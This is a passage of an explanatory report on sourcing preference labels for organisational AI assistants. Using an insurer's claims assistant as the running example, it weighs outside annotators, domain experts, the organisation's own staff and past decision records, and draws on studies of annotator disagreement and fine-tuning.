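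Suppose the insurer's sales staff score answer A 9 and answer B 5, while its lawyers score A 2 and B 6. If sales staff supply 80% of the labels, A has the higher average, 7.6 to 5.2. The worst-off rule chooses B because its lowest group score is 5, while A's is 2.

But the rule requires scores that are comparable across groups, and preference labels determine only the gaps between scores within each group. If we add 5 to both of the lawyers' scores, they still prefer B by the same margin, but the worst-off group now gets 7 from A and 5 from B, so A wins. An insurer would first have to put its departments' scores on a common scale. It should also ask whether it wants this rule, because the rule would protect a small department that has misunderstood the policy as much as one that has understood it.

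In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of weighted reward models without using annotator groups or identities. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that favour an answer equals the share of annotators who favour it. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, models with weights of 0.4 and 0.3 might rank A first while a third, with a weight of 0.3, ranks B first. The first model learns from the vote shares, and each later one focuses on what the others still get wrong.

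A developer can then train a separate assistant with each reward model. The developer can show users all the answers, combine them into one, pick the assistant that suits a particular user, or draw one at random according to the weights. On four datasets, sets of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always picks the majority's choice. This is a weak comparison, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also express a 70–30 split through its gap in scores. The set adds several separate points of view, each consistent from one question to the next.

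But these points of view may not belong to any actual person. Suppose 30 of 100 handlers want to refer the water-damage question, and 30 want to refer the question about a stolen bicycle. They could be the same 30 cautious people, or two separate groups who each worry about one type of claim. The vote shares are the same either way, so a calibrated set could contain either one cautious model or two specialised ones. Halpern and colleagues accept that the true mixture cannot be recovered without knowing who cast each vote. An insurer that wanted to ask the cautious handlers for their reasons could not tell who they were.

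### A mistake, a matter of taste or an open question

Suppose five of the insurer's handlers split three to two on three different pairs of answers.

The answers in the first pair differ on the excess, the part of a claim that customers pay themselves. One gives £350, which matches the policy, and the other gives £250. Two handlers chose £250 because they remembered last year's policy. This was a mistake, so the company should correct the labels and make sure that everyone has the current document.

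In the second pair, one answer opens with a few words of sympathy and the other goes straight to the point. The handlers differ in taste, and the company could accept either reply. It can let the assistant adapt to the customer, giving a brisk answer to a brisk question, or choose a house style if it values consistency more.

The third pair concerns the customer with water coming through the ceiling. One answer offers to pay up to £200 for an emergency plumber. The other explains how to shut off the water and promises a call in the morning. No rule covers this, and handlers have no authority to decide how much of the company's money an assistant may promise. The question should go to someone with that authority, such as the head of claims, whose decision then becomes policy.

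Each response does harm when it is applied to the wrong kind of disagreement. If the insurer treats the disagreement about the plumber as a matter of taste, some customers will get £200 and others won't, for no reason the insurer could defend. If it treats the disagreement as a mistake and "corrects" the two dissenters, three people chosen to label data will have set company policy without realising it. And if it refers every difference of tone to the head of claims, the head of claims will waste time reviewing trivial wording, such as greetings.

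The recorded vote is three to two each time. None of the reward models above can tell the cases apart using only the votes, however well it reproduces the spread. Knowing who voted gives some clues. Two dissenters who joined last month may have missed a rule, while two who work in legal may have spotted a gap in one. But either guess could be wrong, so the company still has to ask the dissenters why they disagreed.

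The causes that Zhang and colleagues list also don't determine whether a disagreement is a matter of taste or of company policy. A member of the public may prefer a 53-word answer as a matter of taste, but the shorter answer might omit an exclusion that the insurer always wants mentioned. Similarly, an outside annotator's view on whether to refuse a request is personal, but for the company refusal is a policy question, which the company may not have settled.

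Asking the handlers two questions would sort most cases. The first is whether they would let the other side's preferred answer go out in the company's name. If both sides would, they differ only in taste. If not, the second question is whether any rule or earlier decision settles the matter. If one does, somebody has made a mistake; otherwise, the question is open. This probably takes less time than it seems. OpenAI's summarisation researchers nearly always agreed once they had discussed a comparison, so a short conversation may clear up most disagreements before they reach a manager.

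### If the organisation needs one answer

A manager could reply that the assistant has to give the customer a single answer. It can't say that the company is 60% in favour of paying for a plumber, so a model that preserves the disagreement seems to leave the problem unsolved.

The manager is right about what the customer should receive. Drawing an answer at random from a calibrated set may suit a story-writing tool, but not an insurer. Once the head of claims has decided about the plumber, the insurer should also remove the old three-to-two vote from the training data, or the assistant will keep learning to depart from that decision.

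Even before that decision, the spread in annotators' answers shows which cases need one. A reward model that outputs a single confident score treats the plumber question like the routine ones, so nobody in authority learns that the company has no policy on it. With a measure of disagreement, the insurer can have the assistant answer the routine questions and refer the rest.

Wang and colleagues tested the general idea by letting their model set aside the comparisons it was least certain about. On one benchmark's helpfulness comparisons, it chose the right answer 80.8% of the time overall, and 88.1% of the time when it skipped the most uncertain 30%. Out of 100 cases, it would refer 30 for people to review, including about 11 of its 19 mistakes and 19 cases it had got right. Referring only 10 cases would catch about four mistakes. Whether the review is worth the staff time depends on how serious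 a mistake would be, and a false promise of cover is far more serious than a phone call. Because the benchmark has an answer key, the experiment shows that uncertainty helps to find errors, but it doesn't show that uncertainty finds questions a company has yet to settle.

When there is nobody to refer a case to, for instance at two in the morning, the insurer could favour answers that divide people less. It would do this by subtracting part of the spread in each answer's scores from their average. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 times the spread when choosing among several answers. This helped in every test they report, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points.

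Whether this approach works depends on whose disagreement the model has learned. Outside annotators might disagree about whether an answer is too long but agree that the assistant should offer the £200, because it is kind and the customer is in trouble. A model trained on their votes would refer the answer's length to the head of claims but send the offer without any review.

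## Outside annotators, domain experts and the organisation's own staff

If every outside annotator approves the £200 offer, the insurer could hire annotators who have handled claims at other companies, or take its own handlers off the phones for a few hours a week to label examples. Both would cost more than ordinary contractors, so the insurer needs to know what it would get for the money.

### Who labels data in 2026

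*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real users' conversations with ChatGPT. For each conversation, a contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of answers. According to the instruction guide, answers should reflect the user's intent, help accurately, and sound clear, natural and suitably warm. These are sensible standards for a general chatbot, but an annotator who applied them to the water-damage question could easily choose answer A. Contractors sometimes also see a summary of the user's past ChatGPT use, but an insurer's annotators would need to know more about the company.

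A follow-up report, Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), found that OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. One of the vendors, Mercor, says it hires people for their expertise and judgment. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* (June 2026) describes reporters who do this work, including one who has worked for Meta. So an outside annotator may well be a trained professional. But a reporter hired through a vendor, though able to tell good journalism from bad, doesn't know what a particular newspaper would print.

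Annotators don't always work carefully. Cox found that employers had fired contractors for getting AI to do their work. Another contractor, who had helped to train models for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too.

The arithmetic mostly supports that contractor. If 80% of careful annotators prefer A and a tenth of the workforce chooses at random, A's share of the labels falls only to 77%. Contractors who secretly consult the same chatbot are more worrying, because they will tend to err in the same direction.

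### Six tasks at an investment firm

AIA Labs, Bridgewater's AI research group, was able to see what the firm's own investors might add to contractors' labels. In a study that Thinking Machines published in June 2026, the group tested models on six everyday tasks and counted how often they gave the answer the investors would.

| Task | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|
| Financial articles | Is this relevant to a senior investment professional? |
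| Central bank documents | Does this signal which way interest rates will move? |
| Research documents | Does this help to answer an investor's question? |
| Recurring or mixed reports | Is this all repeated boilerplate, or does it include new analysis, and where does that analysis end? |
| Long documents | Where does the boilerplate begin? |
| Emails | Where does the boilerplate begin? |

The investors found these tasks trivial but had trouble explaining how they decided. For example, one news story was about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland, and another was about a fall in US stocks after he threatened new tariffs on China. Both involved politics and finance, but the investors considered only the second relevant to US markets.

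Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and reorganised some of the tasks, which raised accuracy to the mid-70s. The best model reached 78.2%, just short of the 80% that investors wanted before they would trust a system in their daily work. Software that searches for better prompts automatically didn't improve on the experts' versions.

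The researchers also trained Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and its accuracy rose from 44.8% to 84.7%. At that rate, it would make about 153 mistakes on 1,000 documents, compared with 218 for the best prompted model. It also cost 13.8 times less to run.

These results give some support to the view that general training plus good instructions is enough. The trained model scored about 35 points above the frontier models' starting average, and the best prompted model scored about 28 points above it. An organisation satisfied with 78% might reasonably stop at prompting. But Bridgewater's own experts wrote the instructions, and it is hard to see how a contractor could have. The firm needed its insiders' knowledge for the prompts as well as the labels.

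Some of the remaining gain came from changes to the training method rather than from better labels. A standard method took Qwen to only 73.5%, worse than the best prompted model. The rest came from changes such as alternating batches of different tasks and letting the model learn from its own best earlier version.

It is also unclear how much of the gain involved investors' taste. Three of the six tasks mostly involve finding boilerplate, which most careful readers could probably do. For the three relevance tasks, the researchers report an F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the relevant documents without flagging many irrelevant ones. The F1 score rose from 89% with the standard method to 93% with the final one, while average accuracy over all six tasks rose by 11 points. F1 and accuracy aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that much of the later improvement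 came from spotting boilerplate.

### Repairing the contractors' labels

Bridgewater originally bought its training labels from vendors whose annotators were not experts. Models trained on them did poorly, and when the researchers read the reasoning that a model had written out, they realised that many of the labels were wrong. Investors' time was too expensive for them to relabel everything, so the researchers used a model to choose what the investors should check:

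1. Train a model on the contractors' labels.
2. Ask that model to label the same documents.
3. Pick out the documents where the model and the contractors disagree.
4. Send only those documents to the investors, and replace any label they consider wrong.
5. Use the corrected labels for training, and test the result on documents kept out of the training set.

This works because a model learns a general pattern more easily than an isolated exception. Suppose contractors nearly always mark stories about tariffs as relevant, but one of them is in a hurry and marks such a story as irrelevant. The model will probably still call it relevant, so the story goes to an investor. A disagreement can also mean that the document is difficult, in which case an investor should probably look at it anyway. (The model mustn't train for so long that it memorises every label, because it would then agree with the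 contractors' slips too.)

The method has a blind spot, however. If the contractors all make the same mistake, the model learns the mistake and agrees with them.

Suppose contractors label 1,000 articles and get 160 wrong. Sixty of the errors are scattered slips. The other 100 are on stories about small stock-market listings, which the contractors always mark as relevant but Bridgewater's investors don't want to read. The model learns from these 100 consistent examples that small listings are relevant. It flags the 60 slips and 40 difficult articles that were labelled correctly. The investors check the 100 flagged articles and fix the 60 slips, which raises the accuracy of the labels from 84% to 90%. They never see the stories about small listings, so the final model learns to recommend them.

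An organisation should expect errors of this kind wherever its judgment differs from common sense. If every contractor thinks the insurer's assistant should confirm cover, a model trained on their labels will learn to confirm it, and nobody will ask a claims handler to check.

The investors could guard against this with little extra work by checking a random sample of the articles that the model didn't flag. In the example, 100 of those 900 articles have the wrong label. If the investors read 50 at random, they would find five or six of the errors on average, and the chance of finding none is well under 1%. They would notice that the errors were all about small listings and could correct the whole category. The Bridgewater researchers don't describe a check like this. Their final test compares the model with the investors, so shared errors would lower its score, but they don't report what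 kinds of mistakes made up the remaining 15%.

### What the Bridgewater study leaves open

The contractors assigned documents to categories or marked where a passage began, rather than choosing between two answers. A label such as "irrelevant" is an absolute judgment, so it contains information that a pairwise preference label lacks. The study is evidence that outsiders may not know what an organisation wants, but it doesn't test how much a pairwise comparison could convey if they did.

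The researchers also give no score for a model trained on the uncorrected labels, saying only that such models performed poorly, so we can't tell how much the investors' corrections helped. They don't report how often two investors agree with each other, either. If investors at the firm agree on only 88% of documents, a model at 84.7% has little left to learn from them, but if they agree on 99%, it has a lot.

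The published results cover only the data that Bridgewater could make public. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the figures come from an internal evaluation and that both companies have something to sell. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the service that Bridgewater used to train its model. The study mentions GPT 5.2 and 5.4, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, although the researchers saw little improvement from one version to the next on these tasks.

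### Expertise and membership

Bridgewater's contractors lacked its investors' training in finance and knowledge of the firm. The study can't show which mattered more, because it included no investors from other firms.

Suppose an organisation gives the same 100 cases to three groups. Contractors match its decisions in 60 cases, outside experts in 80, and its own staff in 90. Expertise then accounts for 20 of the extra matches, and working at the organisation accounts for the other 10. The organisation could therefore hire outside experts for most of its labelling and save its own staff for the cases that outside experts get wrong.

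The proportions probably differ between tasks, even within one firm. An economist from another fund could probably judge whether a central bank's statement hints at higher interest rates. But whether a small company's listing is worth reading about depends on what the reader's own fund invests in.

Likewise, on the water-damage question, an experienced handler from a rival company would immediately see that answer A promises too much, but might still let an assistant confirm cover for a burst pipe.

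### How often experts agree

If experts in a field nearly always agreed, belonging to the organisation would add little to an annotator's expertise, because most competent organisations would make the same decisions. Several recent studies have measured how often experts agree.

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of medical answers from AI models. For part of it, physicians judged whether an answer met a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. In most cases two physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They said that the criterion was met 77% of the time, and two people answering at random in that proportion would agree about 65% of the time. The physicians' 77.5% agreement therefore gives a kappa, which corrects for chance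 agreement, of only about 0.36.

Choosing the physicians more carefully would have done little to reduce disagreement. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points.

Missing information made more difference. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was unclear or lacked facts that someone could have supplied, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed in only 13.4%. This is good evidence that experts also need facts missing from the prompt. But the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest is unexplained. Some of it may be physicians changing their minds, but Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't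 check this because no physician judged the same case twice.

Physicians disagreed most about when to seek more context (30.0%) and when to refer someone for emergency care (25.8%). An insurer similarly has to decide when its assistant should ask for details and when it should call a handler.

In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used a method closer to preference labelling, asking professionals to choose between finished pieces of work from their own occupation. The 44 occupations included law, nursing and finance. The pieces were unlabelled, some by people and some by models, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. The researchers scored two graders' agreement as 1 if they gave the same verdict, 0 if they chose opposite winners, and 0.5 if one chose a winner and the other called a tie. Agreement averaged 71%.

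That is close to the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's screened contractors, who compared much simpler answers. The tasks and measures differ too much to rank the two groups, but people with years of experience clearly still disagreed.

GDPval also leaves out much of what distinguishes one organisation from another. The prompts supply the full context, and the researchers excluded tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge. When they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was needed. An insurer's new annotators would face a similar problem. The experts recruited for the project had worked for employers as varied as the insurer Aetna and BBC News, so some of the disagreement among professionals may reflect what different employers had taught them, though we can't tell how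 much from the 71% figure.

Agreement varies widely between fields, and even within medicine. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an evaluation of a research product, measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement among experts was 0.75 on sepsis but only 0.20 on immunology, though the immunology figure comes from just 16 claims. Shared guidelines don't guarantee agreement. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), three academic urologists reviewed transcripts of 124 consultations and used the same guidelines to judge which of an AI system's warnings were meaningful. They reached only slight to fair agreement, so the system's accuracy depended on which urologist the researchers treated as correct.

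Journalism has the same difficulty. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, gives the example of a claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Experts could reasonably disagree about how much evidence "most" requires. Because agreement was fairly low, the researchers had their most senior experts settle the final labels and issue guidance on ambiguous claims. Newspaper editors do the same when they decide what evidence a reporter needs before writing "most".

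### When experts follow different philosophies

In some fields, experts disagree because they have different ideas of what good work is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four AI models gave to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used the same instructions and scored each answer on eight factors.

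The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, where relying on an average rating would be most dangerous. They agreed most about answers on ADHD.

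Interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists scored the same answer differently because each applied a different but coherent approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged in the conversation, and the third paid most attention to the person's culture. On a five-point scale, the gap between two psychiatrists' typical ratings was as large as 1.69 points. Averaging their ratings could favour an answer that none of the three would give.

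The study had only three psychiatrists, so it can't show how common each approach is. They also judged single messages without the patient's history, which would make anyone's ratings less reliable. But the study does show that an organisation would have to choose between the approaches itself. A crisis line could reasonably put safety first, while a long-term counselling service might care more about keeping people talking. Either could hire excellent psychiatrists who would label its data by the other's standards.

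### AI judges that match the average expert

Organisations can now get something close to an average expert opinion from a model. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) rechecked 3,000 HealthBench judgments and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely (0.707, where 1 is perfect agreement) than they agreed with one another (0.681). In GDPval, an automated grader agreed with professionals 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than they agreed with each other.

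A model can agree with each expert more often than the experts agree with one another, even if it knows no more than they do. Suppose three experts judge 30 answers, and each makes three mistakes that neither of the others makes. Any two of them agree on 24 answers, but a model that always follows the majority agrees with each expert on 27. The Redpine evaluation therefore treats a similar result as agreement with a noisy panel, not as evidence that the model is better than the panel.

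If an AI judge can apply a field's general standards about as well as an outside expert, an organisation has less reason to hire outside experts for routine labelling and can spend more on its own staff. It would still need to check whether the judge catches the mistakes that matter most. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* warns that high overall agreement can hide missed failures. If 5 of 100 medical notes leave out an emergency instruction, a judge that approves every note agrees with the clinicians on 95 of them but misses all 5 dangerous ones.

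### What experts label and how they decide

Even well-qualified labellers may not judge cases as they would at work. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months in 2019 following managers at a large US hospital, mostly practising radiologists, as they assessed five AI tools for reading medical images. All five tools had high reported accuracy against labels from qualified experts or other medical evidence, but they all disappointed the managers when the hospital tried them.

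One reason was that labelling had removed information that radiologists normally use. The people labelling images for the mammogram tool for breast cancer had not seen the patients' earlier scans, because the developers wanted them to judge the same picture as the model. In ordinary practice, the profession regards ignoring earlier scans as malpractice. The managers had a similar complaint about a breast ultrasound tool, which used two cropped images and ignored the rest of the patient's case.

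Local standards also differed. A tool for estimating children's bone age had a reported accuracy of 0.989 out of 1. Its developers had averaged the judgments of three paediatric radiologists. But hospitals use different reference books and methods to estimate bone age. When the tool's answers differed from the hospital's, a manager wondered whether the staff had learned a different standard.

The chest X-ray tool is the clearest example of why membership of the organisation matters. It sorted scans into normal and abnormal so that urgent patients could move to the front of the queue. For the hospital's trial, managers changed the label for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, from abnormal to normal, which changed how many patients the tool would move up the queue. The original labels were not medically wrong, but the radiologists who made them couldn't have known which conditions this hospital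 wanted to treat as urgent, and more medical training would not have helped.

Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish between "know-what", the conclusion an expert reaches, and "know-how", the way they reach it. A radiologist may compare old scans, order another test or ask a colleague, but the final label records none of this. The study covered image-classification tools at one hospital, so it can't show how large the effect would be for language models. Some of the tools may also have struggled because the hospital's scans were messier than the research images used to train them. But missing information, such as old scans, would be a problem in any labelling project that shows people less than they see at work.

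The insurer could easily make this mistake with its own staff. A handler who gets the water-damage question at work opens the customer's policy, looks at earlier claims and may ring the customer to find out whether the pipe burst. If the insurer shows the same handler only the question and two answers, and expects 60 labels an hour, the handler has to guess which kind of leak it was, much as a contractor would. With the customer's file open and time to ask a colleague, handlers would label more slowly, but they would be making the decision the company wants the model to learn. They have often already made that decision in their ordinary work.

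## Learning from an organisation's past decisions

An insurer that has answered customers for twenty years has an archive of questions, policies and replies. This archive is its decision record, meaning its past cases and what it decided in each. The insurer has already paid the people who made those decisions, and they knew that customers would act on their replies.

The simplest way to use the record is supervised fine-tuning. The model reads a case and gives each possible decision a probability. Training adjusts the model to minimise

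loss = −log P(recorded decision)

averaged over the past cases. If a handler referred a customer to the claims desk and the model gave that decision a probability of 60%, the loss is 0.51. At 10%, it is 2.30. A pairwise preference label leaves the passing mark open, whereas each past decision shows on which side of the company's line a case fell.

### Pitches from eight social sciences

Academic journals are a good place to test this idea, because they have been sorting papers for decades. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) divided the journals of eight fields into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. The researchers assigned the tiers themselves in management, their own field. In the other fields, experts nominated journals for each tier, and the researchers checked the nominations against citation figures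 and published rankings.

Each paper was assigned the tier of the journal that published it. A language model then condensed the paper into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, authors and journal name. One example pitch is for a study of whether applicants who list video gaming on a CV seem more or less employable than those who list volleyball.

The researchers fine-tuned a separate set of models for each field, using between 2,094 pitches (sociology) and 5,593 (economics), each labelled with its tier. They tested the models on papers published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Before fine-tuning, the same models scored between 22.5% and 31.5%. Training three models in all eight fields cost about $80 in fees and took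 about 72 hours on a high-end chip.

In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, along with 174 junior researchers, to judge the 120 test pitches.

| Who or what judged the pitches | Share placed in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Eleven frontier models, on average | 31.1% |
| Best of those models (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
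| Editors and board members, on average | 36.2% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Best fine-tuned model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |

The best fine-tuned model has only 4 billion parameters and is much smaller than the frontier models it beat. The frontier models tended to rate pitches too highly. Six of the eleven never rated a pitch "limited", although a quarter of the pitches were. These models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but moving from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 raised average accuracy across the eight fields by only about four points.

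### The same order, different cut-offs

The editors chose the same tier only slightly more often than expected by chance. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.047. Their Krippendorff's alpha was higher, at 0.307, because kappa counted only exact matches, while the version of alpha that the researchers used treats a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one.

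Suppose two editors rate the same three pitches. The stricter editor calls them strong, fair and limited, while the more generous one calls them exceptional, strong and fair. They put the pitches in the same order but never choose the same tier. Their kappa is −0.38, worse than chance, while their alpha is 0.57.

Something like this probably happened among the real editors. Gong and colleagues conclude that the editors shared a rough sense of quality but drew the boundaries in different places. An alpha of 0.307 is low enough that they may also have disagreed considerably about the order.

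Scoring people on exact tiers can therefore hide what they know. An editor who rated the limited papers correctly and every other paper one tier too low would get 25% of the tiers right, no better than guessing. But given two papers from different tiers, that editor would still rate the better one higher in five of the six possible combinations of tiers, and would rate the two equally in the sixth.

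In a test of ranking alone, given only to models, each model saw 300 pairs of management pitches from different tiers and picked the better pitch in each pair. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% before fine-tuning and 84.3% afterwards, while three frontier models scored between 74.0% and 78.7%. So models that were almost useless at naming the tier were still fairly good at picking the better pitch.

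A rough calculation can separate skill at ordering pitches from skill at drawing the boundaries between tiers. It assumes that a model's impression of a pitch follows a bell curve centred on a level set by the pitch's tier, and that the four levels are evenly spaced. GPT-5.2 put 78.7% of the pairs in the right order, so with the best boundaries it could have named the right tier for about 46% of the pitches. It got 31.0% right. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1's score on pairs corresponds to about 53%, and it got 55.0% right.

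By the same estimate, GPT-4.1's better ranking accounted for only about nine points of its roughly 30-point gain from a starting score near 25%. Most of the gain came from learning where the journals set their cutoffs. These numbers depend on the bell curve assumption, but that assumption is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

This gives the insurer a reason to use its own records even if outsiders' preferences are sensible. A general model can probably already identify the more careful of two replies about water damage, but it can't determine how careful a reply has to be before this company will send it.

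### Training a model to explain its verdict

Gong and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote out its reasoning before naming a tier. It earned 1 point for the right tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring tier and nothing for any other tier. It also earned nothing if its reasoning supported a different tier from its answer. Accuracy reached 40.3%, compared with 55.0% to 59.2% for the models that had learned only to name the tier.

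The researchers' explanation is that editorial judgment is largely tacit knowledge, in Polanyi's sense, so making a model spell it out in steps interferes with it. The scoring may also have contributed. A model that couldn't distinguish between the tiers would earn 0.4 points on average by always answering "strong" and 0.325 by always answering "exceptional", because a middle tier has two neighbours. The reward therefore favoured middle-tier answers when the model was uncertain.

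Written reasoning worked much better in another study. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of two papers would get more citations, using 720,341 pairs matched by field and date. The models reasoned in writing and were rewarded only for picking the right paper. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7% for a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. An answer counted as correct only if the model also picked the right paper when the order of the two was swapped.

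That is about 160 times as many examples as the management models had, and choosing between two papers requires no cut-offs. The weak result in management may therefore be due more to the data and the reward than to reasoning itself. An insurer with a few thousand files should probably start with plain fine-tuning, which is also far cheaper.

The two studies also differ in that one learns from journal tiers, which reflect what editors decided, and the other from citations, which reflect how other researchers later used the paper. Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to build up and depend partly on the journal's prestige. The insurer has both kinds of record too, since it knows what its handlers told customers and which replies later led to a complaint. If it wants a model that decides as its handlers do, it should train on the replies. The complaints would help it identify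 the replies it regrets.

### Old decisions and new standards

A company's old files can reflect standards it no longer uses. Gong and colleagues trained one model on management papers from 2015 to 2020 and another of the same kind on recent papers, then tested both on the same recent pitches. The model trained on older papers scored 46.7%, against 58.3% for the other. It rated about 50% more pitches as exceptional than it should have. The researchers think the top journals have become harder to get into, so work they would once have accepted is now rejected.

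Part of the drop may be due to a shortage of data, since the older set had fewer examples (3,368) than the recent one (4,479). But a shortage of data wouldn't obviously make a model too generous. The result also resembles what Chen and colleagues found among Chatbot Arena voters, who became harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. Tong and colleagues' model, which only had to rank papers, did as well on papers from 2025 (83.1%) as on those from its training period. This is consistent with the ranking of papers being more stable than the cut-offs, though one year is a short test.

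Suppose the insurer let its staff confirm cover until 2024 and then told them to stop. Its archive has 8,000 replies that confirm cover and 2,000 that refer the customer to a handler. A model trained on all 10,000 replies without their dates would learn to confirm cover about 80% of the time.

Most of the lessons in the files from before 2024 still hold, so the insurer would do best to remove or correct the files that the new rule affects and keep the rest. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that old labels were still useful for training models that help Airbnb's customer support staff. Training on a mixture of old and new labels made the search for relevant documents more precise than training on new labels alone, by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent ones.

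### Did the models really beat the editors?

The gap between 59.2% and 41.6% is easy to misread because a journal's tier is only a rough measure of a paper's quality, and an even rougher measure of the quality of its idea. The journals judged whole papers, while the editors in the study saw only a paragraph. A good idea can end up in a modest journal because the experiment was poor, and excellent data can get a dull idea into a top one. An editor who recognised a good idea in a badly executed paper would therefore have lost a mark.

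The editors also had little time and no practice. In the survey, they were asked to rate the quality of each idea, and the median editor spent about 15 minutes on roughly eight pitches. The model had been trained on 4,479 pitches labelled with the answers. An editor who had studied the same examples might also have done better.

Each pitch had only about three expert ratings, which is not many for a majority vote. If three people choose among four tiers at random, they all choose different tiers 37.5% of the time. In the study, no tier clearly won the vote for 31 of the 120 pitches, which the 41.6% figure excludes.

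Leaving out the ties doesn't explain the gap, however. On the remaining 89 pitches, two fine-tuned models working together got 62.9% right. They were right where the editors were wrong on 32 pitches, and the reverse happened on 13. More votes might have helped the editors a little, since the junior researchers reached 40.8% with about 21 ratings per pitch, compared with an estimated 36.1% for a junior panel the size of the editors'.

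The fine-tuned models are better at predicting which tier of journal published a paper, given a short description of it. The study can't show whether they are also better at judging ideas.

The models may also have learned to recognise topics. The exceptional tier in management includes the *Strategic Management Journal*, while the limited tier includes the *Journal of Personnel Psychology*. A model could do fairly well by placing corporate strategy at the top and hiring tests at the bottom. In psychology, where accuracy was highest, the strong tier contains only four journals, one of which covers environmental psychology.

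Gong and colleagues reply that if surface clues were enough, models would have done better than chance before fine-tuning. This isn't convincing, because a model could learn which topics the researchers' tiers happen to favour only through fine-tuning. When the researchers tested the management models on the other seven fields, average accuracy fell to between 32.4% and 37.9%. That is still above chance, so the models had learned something more general, but not much.

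A better check is to compare papers on the same topic, as Tong and colleagues did with 245 pairs. Training still improved both of their Qwen3 models by at least eight points. The insurer could run a similar check with pairs of water-damage claims that its handlers decided differently. If the model can't tell the two claims in a pair apart, it has probably learned only that water claims tend to end in a referral.

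### One organisation's own records

The journal study is also limited as evidence about organisations, because a field has many journals, each with its own editors. The exceptional tier in management has six journals, and a model that learns what they have in common doesn't learn what one would accept and another would turn down.

News sites let researchers study organisations one at a time, because editors decide every day which stories to put at the top of the page. Welsh, Kaz and colleagues collected pictures of more than 3,000 news homepages over several years for *NewsHomepages* (2025). They trained a separate model for each of 31 outlets to predict which of two neighbouring stories the editors had made more prominent. In a sample of 13 outlets, accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 82.0%, with *The Wall Street Journal* at 70.0%.

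Accuracy can overstate how well some of these models perform. The model for Breitbart, a right-wing site, was 68.9% accurate, but only 14% of the stories that it picked as more prominent really were. When the researchers used each outlet's model to rank other outlets' stories, Breitbart and the left-wing magazine *Mother Jones* had some of the most similar preferences in the study, even though they cover different subjects. Organisations with opposing politics can evidently still share much of their sense of what makes a story big.

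The closest match to the insurer is a company that handles warranty claims. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) used millions of its past claims to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The model reads a customer's complaint and the cause of the fault, then writes what should be done. In about 80% of test cases, its answer was nearly identical to the action on file, and it did much better than general-purpose commercial models.

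This shows that a small model can learn to write what a company's staff would have written. It is weaker evidence that a model can learn the company's judgment, because any competent mechanic would know how to fix most broken air conditioners, and some of the model's advantage must come from having learned the company's wording and categories. Deciding whether to pay a claim is harder for an insurer, and the staff still made that decision.

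The Airbnb study recorded decisions as staff made them. For more than 5,000 live cases, 40 support agents saw two suggested replies, chose the better one, and noted whether they would use it and why. They also marked which company documents were relevant and what information was missing. Reviewers then checked whether each agent's labels fitted what the agent had actually told the customer. Labels for the choice between replies fitted 83.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for labels made away from live cases.

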